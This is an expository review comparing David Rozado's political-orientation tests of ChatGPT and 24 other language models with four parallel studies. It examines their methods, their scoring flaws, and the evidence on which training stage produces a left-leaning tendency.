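# David Rozado's findings on the political leanings of language models, compared with four parallel studies

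## Rozado's tests of ChatGPT and 24 other models

David Rozado is an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in Dunedin, New Zealand, who studies bias in AI systems. Between December 2022 and January 2024 he gave political questionnaires first to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, and then to 24 models from a wide range of developers. He concluded that most of the models' answers scored left of centre on most of the questionnaires. Four other teams studied a similar question in the same period, using different measures. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) used voting advice quizzes, which match a voter's answers to the positions of parties. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while impersonating a partisan. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 14 models and looked for the source of their leanings in the training text.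 Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with US opinion polls.

### Training stages and the Political Compass

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next piece of text. Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which can only continue a passage, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case mostly instructions paired with good responses. Many also add human-feedback training, in which people rate the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Rozado's main findings concern the resulting conversational models, such as ChatGPT.

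Rozado gave the models political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that turn answers to political statements into a position on one or more scales. The test that appears most often in this literature is the Political Compass, a website with 62 statements and four allowed answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each answer shifts the taker's total on an economic axis, from left to right, or on a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, and the site reports the totals as two coordinates between −10 and +10. For instance, disagreeing that a freer market makes a freer people moves the taker to the left on the economic axis. "Libertarian" here means permissive about authority and private morals. Views on free markets count on the economic axis, so a taker can be both libertarian and far to the left.

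The Political Compass test has no neutral answer. Someone who would say "it depends" to all 62 statements must still agree or disagree with each one, and scores at the centre only if those answers cancel out.

### ChatGPT, December 2022 to January 2023

On 5 and 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Rozado gave it four political tests: the Political Compass, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. In *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, Rozado (2022) reported left-leaning results on all four. ChatGPT's answers were against the death penalty and in favour of a minimum wage, higher taxes on the rich and a right to benefits for people who refuse to work. When he asked directly about its politics, it replied that it was neutral. Rozado objected to a chatbot giving left-leaning answers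 while claiming to be neutral. He thought a public chatbot should state facts where evidence settles a matter and avoid taking sides on questions of value.

ChatGPT's answers to individual statements varied slightly even then. It answered "disagree" when Rozado gave it the statement about free markets and free people, but "strongly disagree", with a justification, when Rob Lownie of UnHerd (2022) gave it the same statement that week.

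About two weeks later Rozado repeated the four tests on the ChatGPT version of 15 December and found that some scores had moved towards the centre. He reported this shift on three of the four tests in his newsletter, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* quotes, but on only two in his later journal article. At the time he suspected that OpenAI was moderating the model, and he welcomed its attempts to argue both sides of an issue.

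Rozado dropped that interpretation in January. OpenAI updated ChatGPT again on 9 January, and he then gave it a much larger set of 15 tests, one of them in Spanish. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (Rozado, 2023), a short article published in *Social Sciences* on 2 March, reported left-leaning results on 14 of the tests and a centrist score on the other, the Nolan Test.

The count of 14 calls for some caution. The January version of ChatGPT refused several questions on the Pew quiz, so Rozado used his result from the 15 December version, which had supposedly been moderated but still came out left of centre on that quiz. The tests also overlap. Six of the 15 come from a single website, IDRlabs, and one of those six is the Spanish edition of another, so there are rather fewer than 15 independent readings. Rozado ran the tests by hand because OpenAI did not yet offer the public a way to query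 ChatGPT automatically, and he could not repeat each test often enough to estimate how much the scores vary.

Some of the leftward lean that Rozado found was gone within months. In May 2023 Fujimoto and Takemoto, of the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan, ran seven of the same tests 20 times each on the 1 March version of ChatGPT. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the model scored 2.8% to the right on the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, where Rozado's result had been about 30% to the left. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, the leftward score fell from 75% to 16.9%. Fujimoto and Takemoto broke ties between equally frequent answers in favour of the more partisan one, which if anything would have made the model look more partisan. The Political Compass was the outlier this time, at 30.0% left and 48.2% libertarian.

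Fujimoto and Takemoto suggest that OpenAI's updates had reduced the leaning, but they could not check because the January version was no longer available. They attribute the Political Compass result to the test's lack of a neutral option. On the Political Coordinates Test in English, the March model had mostly chosen "neither agree nor disagree", and people are known to give more extreme answers on questionnaires without such an option. This explains the size of the Political Compass scores better than their direction, since a model with no leaning should pick each side about equally often when it cannot give a neutral answer.

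### The 24-model study

For *The political preferences of LLMs*, published in *PLOS ONE* on 31 July 2024, Rozado (2024) wrote scripts to run the tests, which removed the limits of testing by hand. He ran them between December 2023 and January 2024. He chose 11 tests, most of them for their rank in Google's search results and two, the Nolan Test and Eysenck's Political Test, for their academic background. The 24 conversational models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Twitter's Grok, Alibaba's Qwen, and openly available models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. He left out near-duplicate versions of the same model. Every model took every test ten times, for a total of 2,640 test runs and 96,240 questions.

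The script asked each question in a new chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. It added a neutral phrase before the question, drawn at random from a set of 18, and another after the list of allowed answers, drawn at random from a set of 28. The closing phrase, such as "I select the answer:", prompted the model to choose one of the allowed answers. Varying the phrases at random kept any one wording from biasing a whole run.

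Models often reply with a paragraph when the test requires a single option. Rozado therefore used a second model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, to identify which allowed answer each reply matched, if any, a method called stance detection. To check this step, he rated 119 replies himself, and his ratings matched the model's on 93% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree, was a high 0.91, although Rozado was the only human rater.

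If a model refused to choose or wrote something incoherent, the script asked again, up to ten times. After that it left the item blank, except on three tests that do not allow blanks, where it filled in a random answer. Only 105 answers were filled in this way, so the retries matter more for interpreting the scores. If a model declined nine times and picked a side on the tenth, only the tenth reply was recorded. The scores therefore reflect the answers models gave, but not how readily they gave them.

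The table shows the 24 models' average score on each test. Negative scores indicate left-leaning or libertarian answers. The World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Nolan Test instead rate support for economic and personal freedom, with a midpoint of 50.

| Test | Scales | Result for the 24 models |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | economic; social | −3.69; −4.19 |
| Political Spectrum Quiz | left to right; libertarian to authoritarian | −3.19; no significant leaning |
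| Political Coordinates Test | left to right; libertarian to communitarian | −11.43; −22.47 |
| Eysenck's Political Test | social democrat to conservative; tender- to tough-minded | −11.68; tender-minded |
| World's Smallest Political Quiz | economic; personal freedom | 33.25; 70.79 |
| Nolan Test | economic; personal freedom | no significant leaning; 57.35 |
| Political Typology Quiz (Pew) | one scale, left to right | left of centre |
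| 8 Values Test | four left-leaning and four right-leaning values | closer to all four left-leaning values |
| Ideologies Test | four ideologies | furthest from the hard right |
| iSideWith, US edition | agreement with four parties | closer to Democrats and Greens |
| iSideWith, UK edition | agreement with five parties | closer to Labour, Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin |

On the Political Compass, the models hold a moderate position, a little over a third of the way from the centre to the edge. They cluster closely. The standard deviation across models was 1.74 on the economic axis and 1.63 on the social one, and the average lies more than two standard deviations from zero on both. The models came from companies with quite different owners and markets, and Rozado calls their similarity noteworthy.

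The Ideologies Test gives weaker support than its place in the table might suggest. Its results separated the hard right from the other three categories, and progressivism from right liberalism, but showed no significant difference between left and right liberalism. A model could produce that pattern by rejecting the hard right and having few other preferences.

The two iSideWith quizzes measure how much a test-taker agrees with each party. In the US edition, the models agreed significantly more with the Democratic and Green parties than with the Republican and Libertarian parties, and party accounted for 82% of the variation in agreement scores. In the UK edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists, and party accounted for 89% of the variation. The Libertarian Party's low score is consistent with the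 models' libertarian score on the Political Compass, because the party combines social permissiveness with free-market economics and the models' answers matched only the social permissiveness.

### The Nolan Test and the problem of the centre

The Nolan Test classified most models as centrist. Their economic score did not differ significantly from the midpoint, and their personal-freedom score was only slightly above it. The same test had classified ChatGPT as centrist a year earlier, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

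The Nolan Test was the only one of the 11 tests to place the models at the centre. That result would matter little if the tests could be checked against an independent measure of the political centre, but none exists. Each test's author sets the centre by choosing the statements and their weights, so "left of centre" means left of the point that author chose. The result is harder to dismiss because another of the 11 tests, the World's Smallest Political Quiz, is closely related to the Nolan Test. Both descend from a chart that the American libertarian David Nolan drew up around 1970, and both rate economic and personal freedom. Yet the same 24 models came out as progressives on the Quiz and centrists on the Nolan Test. The difference must lie in the questions and the scoring, so the headline finding can depend on which of two tests of the same design is used.

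Rozado partly defends the other tests. When he filled them in with random answers, the scores landed near the centre, so the tests do not push every taker to the left whatever their answers. This does not show that an average voter would also score near the centre. If most people agree with most of a test's left-leaning statements, the average voter will score well to the left even though random answers score zero.

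The better support comes from tests that use an outside reference. The Pew quiz compares its takers with the wider population, as Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out, and it put most of the models left of centre. The iSideWith quizzes need no midpoint because they only rank real parties by agreement, though someone still had to choose the questions and code each party's position. Together, these results make it fairly safe to say that the models' answers in early 2024 were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. It is harder to say how far they were from the middle of public opinion, and an average of −3.69 on the Political Compass does not measure that distance. Rozado wrote in 2024 that the Nolan result called for further investigation of the tests' validity. He went further in a 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, *Measuring Political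 Preferences in AI Systems*, writing that such tests "inevitably exhibit their own calibration biases".

Rozado writes in the *PLOS ONE* article that his results are not evidence that companies deliberately put political preferences into their models. Test scores cannot show what a developer intended. If the leaning does enter after the base-model stage, he thinks it may be an unintended by-product of the instructions given to the people who rate answers, or of prevailing cultural norms that the model extends to political topics. His experiments on base models and on fine-tuning bear on where the leaning comes from, but he does not think they can settle the question.

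## ChatGPT compared with political parties and with imagined partisans

Most of the tests Rozado used place the taker relative to a centre that the test's author chose. Two other studies of OpenAI's early models made different comparisons, one with real parties and the other with partisans the model impersonated. Both teams concluded that the model leaned left. The party comparison is the better evidence, but each team misinterprets what one of its figures measures.

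### The German and Dutch voting quizzes

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, reported three experiments on the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They pre-registered all three, filing their plans in advance. The first used the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that Germany's federal agency for civic education runs before elections. Parties and visitors answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to the same policy statements, of which the 2021 federal edition had 38. The second experiment used the 30 statements of the StemWijzer, the Dutch site on which the Wahl-O-Mat is modelled, and the third used the 62 statements of the Political Compass.

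The paper's abstract gives the total as 630 statements, but only 130 of them are distinct. The team ran the 38-statement German quiz and the 62-statement Political Compass six times each and the 30-statement Dutch quiz once, which adds up to 630.

Under the scoring rule in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a visitor earns two points with a party for each answer they share, one if only one of them is neutral, and none if their answers are opposite. ChatGPT earned 55 of the 76 possible points with the Greens, or 72.4%. It scored 67.1% with the Socialists (the party Die Linke), 64.5% with the Social Democrats, 55.3% with both the Liberals and the Conservatives, and 38.2% with the Nationalists (the AfD).

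These scores understate how one-sided ChatGPT was when it took a position. It answered "neutral" to 13 of the 38 statements, and a neutral answer earns at least one point with every party, which pulls all the scores towards 50%. On the other 25 statements, its agreement was 82% with the Greens and 30% with the Nationalists. It took the opposite position to the Greens on only four statements. It opposed a general speed limit on motorways, and it favoured abolishing the solidarity surcharge (a supplementary tax), restricting asylum to the politically persecuted, and letting companies decide whether staff may work from home.

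Hartmann and colleagues then repeated the German quiz in five ways: with the same prompts, with the statements in reverse order, with "please respond" and "thank you" added, with each statement negated, and with everything translated into Spanish. The Greens came first or joint first every time. They report two ties with the Socialists, but their figures contain a third, at 71.1% each in the Spanish version.

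The negated version is the most informative. ChatGPT had agreed with 20 of the original statements and disagreed with only five, so its results could have come from a tendency to agree with any statement. That tendency would have moved it towards the opposite parties when "should" was changed to "should not". Instead, its agreement with the Greens and the Socialists rose to 75.0% each.

When the test was repeated with identical prompts, agreement with the Greens fell from 72.4% to 65.8%, about as large a change as any rewording produced, and agreement with the Nationalists rose from 38.2% to 44.7%. In that run, the Conservatives finished barely a point behind the Social Democrats. The ranking is therefore fairly secure only at the top and bottom.

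In the Dutch quiz ChatGPT again matched the Greens best, at 47%, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats at 40% each. These percentages are much lower than the German ones, largely because the two quizzes are scored differently. The Greens' 47% means 14 identical answers out of 30, with no credit for close answers. Under the German rule the same answers would have scored 63%. The Greens led the Socialists by only two statements, and the team ran this quiz only once.

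All six runs of the Political Compass put ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but its individual answers were less uniform than that label suggests. On cannabis, it agreed with the Political Compass statement that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, was neutral on the Wahl-O-Mat proposal to allow controlled sales, and disagreed with the StemWijzer proposal to legalise the trade of Dutch coffee shops. These are different proposals, and a person could hold all three views, but how permissive ChatGPT seemed would have depended on which one a test included.

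### Converting agreement into votes

Hartmann and colleagues also wanted to compare ChatGPT with the German electorate. To do so they turned its agreement with each party, A, into a probability of voting for that party:

p(party) = A(party) ÷ sum of A over all six parties

The six scores add up to 352.8, so the Socialists' score of 67.1 is 19.0% of the total. The party won 4.9% of the vote, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *2021 Bundestag Election* (2021), or 5.4% once the six parties' results are rescaled to total 100%. The gap of 13.7 percentage points is the largest in the comparison, and the paper presents it as ChatGPT's strongest deviation from the voters.

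Most of that gap comes from the formula. A respondent who agreed equally with all six parties would get 16.7% for each, 11.3 points above the Socialists' real share. The table compares ChatGPT's gaps with this respondent's.

| Party | Agreement | Converted share | Election result, rescaled | ChatGPT's gap (points) | Gap with equal agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 67.1% | 19.0% | 5.4% | +13.7 | +11.3 |
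| Social Democrats | 64.5% | 18.3% | 28.1% | −9.9 | −11.5 |
| Greens | 72.4% | 20.5% | 16.2% | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| Liberals | 55.3% | 15.7% | 12.6% | +3.1 | +4.1 |
| Conservatives | 55.3% | 15.7% | 26.4% | −10.7 | −9.7 |
| Nationalists | 38.2% | 10.8% | 11.3% | −0.5 | +5.4 |

ChatGPT's answers account only for the difference between the last two columns, which is about 2.4 points for the Socialists. The conversion puts the Nationalists within half a point of their real result, even though ChatGPT agreed with them least, so it hides the clearest pattern in the data. It also gives the Liberals a misleading surplus of 3.1 points. The paper cites this surplus as support for a libertarian leaning, but ChatGPT agreed with the Liberals less than with the average party.

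A better formula would not solve the whole problem, because votes are a poor measure of what people think about 38 separate issues. *Analysis of the 2021 Bundestag elections* (Tangian, 2022) compared the parties' answers to the same Wahl-O-Mat statements with opinion polls on the same questions. The Social Democrats won the election but ranked fourth at representing public opinion. In 2017 they came second in the election but ranked 22nd on the same measure. Such opinion polls would have been a fairer standard for ChatGPT than election results. None of this affects the ChatGPT study's main finding, its ranking of the parties, which uses the agreement scores directly.

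### Regressing a model on its own personas

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, an article published in the journal *Public Choice* in August 2023, dispensed with parties and test scores altogether. They had the model answer the Political Compass as itself and as various partisans, then measured which partisan its own answers resembled. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, announced the study as a test of "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". The queries actually went to text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model. ChatGPT itself did not use that model, as AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* points out. (AI Snake Oil is a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.)

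For each statement, a single prompt asked for the model's own choice, then the choice of an average Democrat, then that of an average Republican. The team repeated this 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, because the model's answers vary. It coded the answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree" and averaged them, which gave one default average and one persona average for each of the 62 statements. It then fitted a straight line through the 62 pairs:

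Default_i = β₀ + β₁ × Persona_i + ε_i

The slope β₁ is the change in the default answer that goes with a one-step change in the persona's answer. The intercept β₀ is the predicted default answer when the persona strongly disagrees, and ε_i is the error for statement i. The standardized slope is the correlation between the two sets of averages, which ranges from −1, when one falls exactly as the other rises, to 1, when they rise and fall together exactly.

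| Persona | Slope | Intercept | Standardized slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.123 | 0.957 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.478 | 0.935 |
| Average Republican | −0.193 | 1.679 | −0.118 (not significant) |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | 2.793 | −0.859 |

ChatGPT's default answers correlated very strongly with the average Democrat's, showed no clear correlation with the average Republican's, and correlated negatively with the radical Republican's. They also correlated at 0.97 with the answers of a supporter of Lula, the left-wing Brazilian president, and at 0.98 with those of a supporter of Britain's Labour Party. The correlations with supporters of Bolsonaro and of the Conservatives were negative.

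Motoki and colleagues added two checks. In a placebo test, they had the model write questions with no political content, such as whether people prefer films at home or in the cinema. The default answers to these agreed strongly with both the Democrat's and the Republican's, so the word "Democrat" alone does not produce the gap. In the second check, the model answered as members of several professions. Its answers as economists, journalists, professors and government employees were all close to the Democrat's, which broadly matches surveys of those professions. The correlation of 0.94 for journalists still surprised the team, because many American journalists call themselves middle of the road. The answers as businessmen were only slightly closer to the Republican's. The answers as military personnel were closer to the Democrat's, although surveys find more Republicans than Democrats in the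 military.

### Limits of the persona method

An advantage of this design is that each statement serves as its own control, because ChatGPT answers it both by default and as the persona. Nobody has to decide how many points an answer is worth or where the centre lies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, a collection of comments for journalists, Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath objected that the Political Compass is a popular online questionnaire and not a validated research tool. The design partly answers this criticism because the regression does not use the questionnaire's scoring. The result still depends on the choice of statements, though, and a different set of 62 could give a different correlation.

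In the same collection, Stuart Armstrong, of the start-up Aligned AI, pointed out a weakness in this design. The study compares ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gives when playing a partisan, so a model that is bad at playing partisans will look biased even if its ordinary answers are not.

The study's own data give some grounds for this worry. The first statement is that economic globalisation should primarily serve humanity rather than transnational corporations. The average Republican persona agreed more strongly (2.41) than the average Democrat (2.01), while the radical Republican disagreed (0.81). In the averages published with the paper, the Democrat also agreed more than the Republican that the rich are too highly taxed. A Republican persona with muddled answers would by itself push the correlation towards zero.

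The result for military personnel also fits this explanation. Motoki and colleagues treat it as further evidence of a Democratic bias, but it is equally evidence that the model imitates some groups poorly, and the main test depends on the model imitating two groups well. A follow-up by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025), compared ChatGPT with the average American.

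Armstrong's other objection was that many politicised questions have correct answers, so a model might side with one party because that party is more often right, or more often wrong. This is also a problem for Motoki and colleagues' expectation that an unbiased model would show a slope of zero with every persona. The Political Compass includes the statement that astrology accurately explains many things, which an unbiased model could reject along with most Democrats and most Republicans. On such statements, its answers would correlate positively with those of both parties.

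Motoki and colleagues also misread the intercept. They call it the "average disagreement" between the default and the persona, running from 0 for perfect agreement to 3 for perfect disagreement, and they describe the radical Republican's 2.793 as almost at the extreme of that scale. But if, for example, a persona answers "disagree" to half the statements and "agree" to the rest, and the default does the reverse, the regression gives a slope of −1 and an intercept of 3, even though the two answers to each statement are only one step apart. In general, the average difference between the two sets of answers is β₀ + (β₁ − 1) × the persona's average answer. That equals the intercept only when the slope is 1 or the persona strongly disagrees with everything.

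Calculated from the published averages, the mean absolute difference between the default and the average Democrat was 0.18 steps, compared with 0.65 for the average Republican and 0.97 for the radical Republican. The order is the same as in the paper, and the default was closer to the Democrat than to the Republican on 58 of the 62 statements. But the gaps are far smaller than one would expect from intercepts of 1.679 and 2.793.

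The correlations are also limited because they show which way the model's answers lean but not how far. If the model had moved every default answer halfway towards the middle of the scale, its correlation with the Democrat would still have been 0.957. This is why the average and the radical Democrat have almost the same correlation with the default answers.

The most damaging criticism came from the data scientist Colin Fraser. Motoki and colleagues had shuffled the statements but always named the Democrat before the Republican in the prompt. When Fraser put the Republican first, the model's own answers agreed mostly with the Republican. Repeating the prompt a hundred times could not average out this effect, because the order was the same each time. Fraser's check was informal and used ChatGPT, according to the posts quoted in Birchtree's *figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos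 of llms*, so it does not show how text-davinci-003 would have behaved. But Motoki and colleagues could have ruled the problem out by alternating the order or by asking for each persona in a separate chat. Without that control, a correlation of 0.957 is weak evidence of a Democratic leaning.

### Overlap with Rozado's results

The party comparison adds the most to Rozado's finding. It extends the result beyond American politics, and the parties themselves supplied the positions, so nobody had to judge what a Green or a Conservative would answer. Someone still had to choose the 38 statements, but a committee preparing a public service for voters of every party did so. The Wahl-O-Mat also allows a neutral answer. ChatGPT chose it for a third of the statements and still sided mostly with the left on the rest, so the lack of a neutral option on the Political Compass cannot fully explain its left-leaning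 scores there. Because the site issues new statements for every election, other teams can repeat the exercise on newer models. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) and Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025) both did so with the edition for the 2025 federal election.

The persona study also covers Brazil and Britain, but its only standard for how a Lula or Labour supporter would answer is again the model's portrayal of one.

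The three sets of results on early OpenAI models are less independent than their different methods suggest. Rozado tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release, as did Hartmann and colleagues, and Motoki and colleagues tested a closely related OpenAI model. All three studies used the Political Compass, which was the main source of data for Motoki and colleagues. All three also made the model choose from a fixed list of answers, which ordinary users seldom do. Hartmann and colleagues told ChatGPT to reply with only one of the allowed options, but its replies to the two voting quizzes averaged 81 words.

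## Where in training the leaning arises

The studies of parties and personas tested only finished models, so they could not show which stage of training produced the leaning. The other three also examined base models or the effects of further training, and they reached different conclusions. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) points to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, as the source. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) reports a shift towards liberal opinion in some models with human-feedback training. Rozado found no clear leaning in base models.

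### Older models and partisan text

Feng and colleagues gave the Political Compass to 14 models, from Google's 2018 model BERT to GPT-4. BERT and its relatives fill in missing words rather than write replies, so the team put each statement in a prompt that ended "I ___ with this statement" and looked at the ten most likely words for the blank. They compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". A difference of more than 0.3 counted as strong agreement or disagreement. Any smaller difference counted as ordinary agreement or disagreement, even when the model was almost evenly split.

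Text-generating models, such as the GPT series, wrote ten free replies to each statement. The team scored the replies by stance detection and averaged the scores. The scoring matched human judgement for 97% of the replies that took a clear position. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on their own models' replies and found it too inaccurate to use without further training, so the free-text scores may be less reliable than the 97% figure suggests.

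The 14 models were spread across all four quarters of the chart. BERT and its relatives were generally more authoritarian than the GPT models. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because the older models were trained largely on books and the newer ones on web pages, which are more liberal, though they add that human-feedback training may have contributed. Even within GPT-3, the larger Davinci model agreed that a company's only social responsibility is to deliver a profit to its shareholders, while the smaller Ada model did not.

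On average, Feng's models were 2.97 points from the centre on the social axis and only 0.87 on the economic axis. These averages ignore direction, whereas left and right scores cancel out in Rozado's economic average of −3.69. Rozado's models were therefore at least 3.69 points from the economic centre on average, more than four times as far as Feng's. Rozado attributes the difference to the choice of models. Feng's sample mixed fairly outdated fill-in-the-blank models with a few GPT models, some of them small, while Rozado's consisted of conversational models. This explanation is plausible, although the two studies also extracted answers differently.

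In the more important part of Feng's study, the team filtered out hateful content and then continued training two base models, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets and three from the discussion site Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left or towards the libertarian side, and right-leaning text generally moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and training for longer or on more text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

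Training on Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and its economic score by 0.90, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for news. By these figures, Reddit had the larger effect on both axes, although the paper concludes that news has more influence on economic values.

The versions of RoBERTa trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting it against white people. Each group was also generally stricter about misinformation from media on the opposite side.

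The versions of RoBERTa differed only in the added text, so their different leanings are good evidence that training text can change a leaning. They do not show that ordinary web text makes a model lean left. RoBERTa's original training had put it on the authoritarian side, and its developers never turned it into a chatbot.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar and colleagues did not have to define a political centre, because they compared models with real people. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers with the distribution of the public's answers.

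Their measure, representativeness, is the average over all questions of

1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, excluding refusals. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Moving every answer one step along the scale gives a distance of 1, and moving half of them one step gives 0.5.

Suppose that people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered answers and the model always picks the first. To match the model, 30% of people must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. W is then 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four answers would score higher, at 0.83, even though it favored none of them. It would also score 0.83 with a group that split 10/20/30/40, while the model that always picks the first answer would score only 0.33 with that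 group. Since a model can score high by spreading its probability evenly, the difference between its scores for opposing groups is a better sign of its leaning.

The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Training | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
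| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | human feedback | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | human feedback | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | human feedback | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | human feedback | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

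The base models were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes. Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. The scores support this for the two newest models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but the small text-ada-001 remained closer to conservatives and people with lower incomes. AI21's feedback-trained model also stayed closest to moderates and people with lower incomes. Human-feedback training did not have the same effect on every model, which suggests that the data and the people rating the answers matter.

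According to OpenAI, the raters for an earlier project were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues note that these raters resemble the groups OpenAI's models matched best, and that people over 65 were among those all the models matched poorly. They do not claim that the raters caused the pattern, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public.

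Text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals (0.721) than to conservatives (0.683), but it was further from liberals than the base model davinci was (0.774). This is because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while real liberals disagree among themselves. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with the most common answer in each group, it matched liberals and moderates well. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

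OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so the two models differ in both pretraining and later training. The increase in the gap between liberals and conservatives, from 0.001 for davinci to 0.038 for text-davinci-003, may come from either stage.

### Why base models are hard to test

Rozado gave his 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores were near the centre, which may mean that the leaning of conversational models comes from later training, but they were also mostly indistinguishable from the scores of random answers. On average, 42% of the base models' replies were invalid. Replies that seemed valid were often hard to interpret. In a sample of 110 replies, Rozado's own reading matched the automated stance detection only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for conversational models. He calls the result suggestive but inconclusive.

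Rozado's later work found a slight leaning in base models that the tests had missed. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, models wrote freely about parties and ideologies, and another model rated the sentiment from −1 to +1. Base models averaged +0.09 for left-leaning European parties and −0.04 for right-leaning ones, a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.56 for conversational models. For mainstream ideologies, the gap was 0.27 for base models and 0.55 for conversational models. His 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute found the same pattern with American material. Base models leaned slightly left on three of its four methods and came out at the centre only on the political orientation tests. Rozado warns that incoherent text makes any leaning harder to detect, so some of the difference between base and conversational models may come from the measurement.

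Matched base and tuned models allow a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's models do. Faulborn and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions from three open families, Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, using statements from the World Values Survey and the Political Compass. In all three families, the base versions scored close to zero and the tuned versions scored further left. The base results again depended on the prompt's wording. One Llama 2 base model scored moderately left when asked for its opinion on a statement and strongly right when asked to "please respond".

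Researchers can get usable answers from base models by reading probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues did. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, used this method to ask seven pairs of models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 put almost all its probability on the two allowed answers and did not significantly favour or disfavour China. The conversational version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. The study tested preferences between countries, not between left and right, but it shows that a strong preference can appear after pretraining in a model whose base version answered the questions properly. Bladon and Bent say that base models may still have leanings their questions did not reveal.

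### What fine-tuning can do

Rozado also tested whether fine-tuning could shift a model's political leaning. He fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, LeftWingGPT, on 7.6 million tokens (words or parts of words) from left-leaning magazines and books, together with left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had generated. He fine-tuned another, RightWingGPT, on 6.8 million tokens of the right-leaning equivalent. Each moved to the intended side on the political tests. Pretraining uses far more text than this, so a developer could give a model a political leaning cheaply.

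Rozado's experiment does not show that commercial models acquired their leaning through fine-tuning. He chose his text for its politics, whereas developers mostly fine-tune on examples of ordinary tasks. He also started from a conversational model that already leaned left, so the experiment does not reproduce the step from a base model to a chatbot. To show that fine-tuning caused the leaning in a commercial model, a researcher would need its base version, the data its developer used, and a reliable measurement of the leaning before and after fine-tuning.

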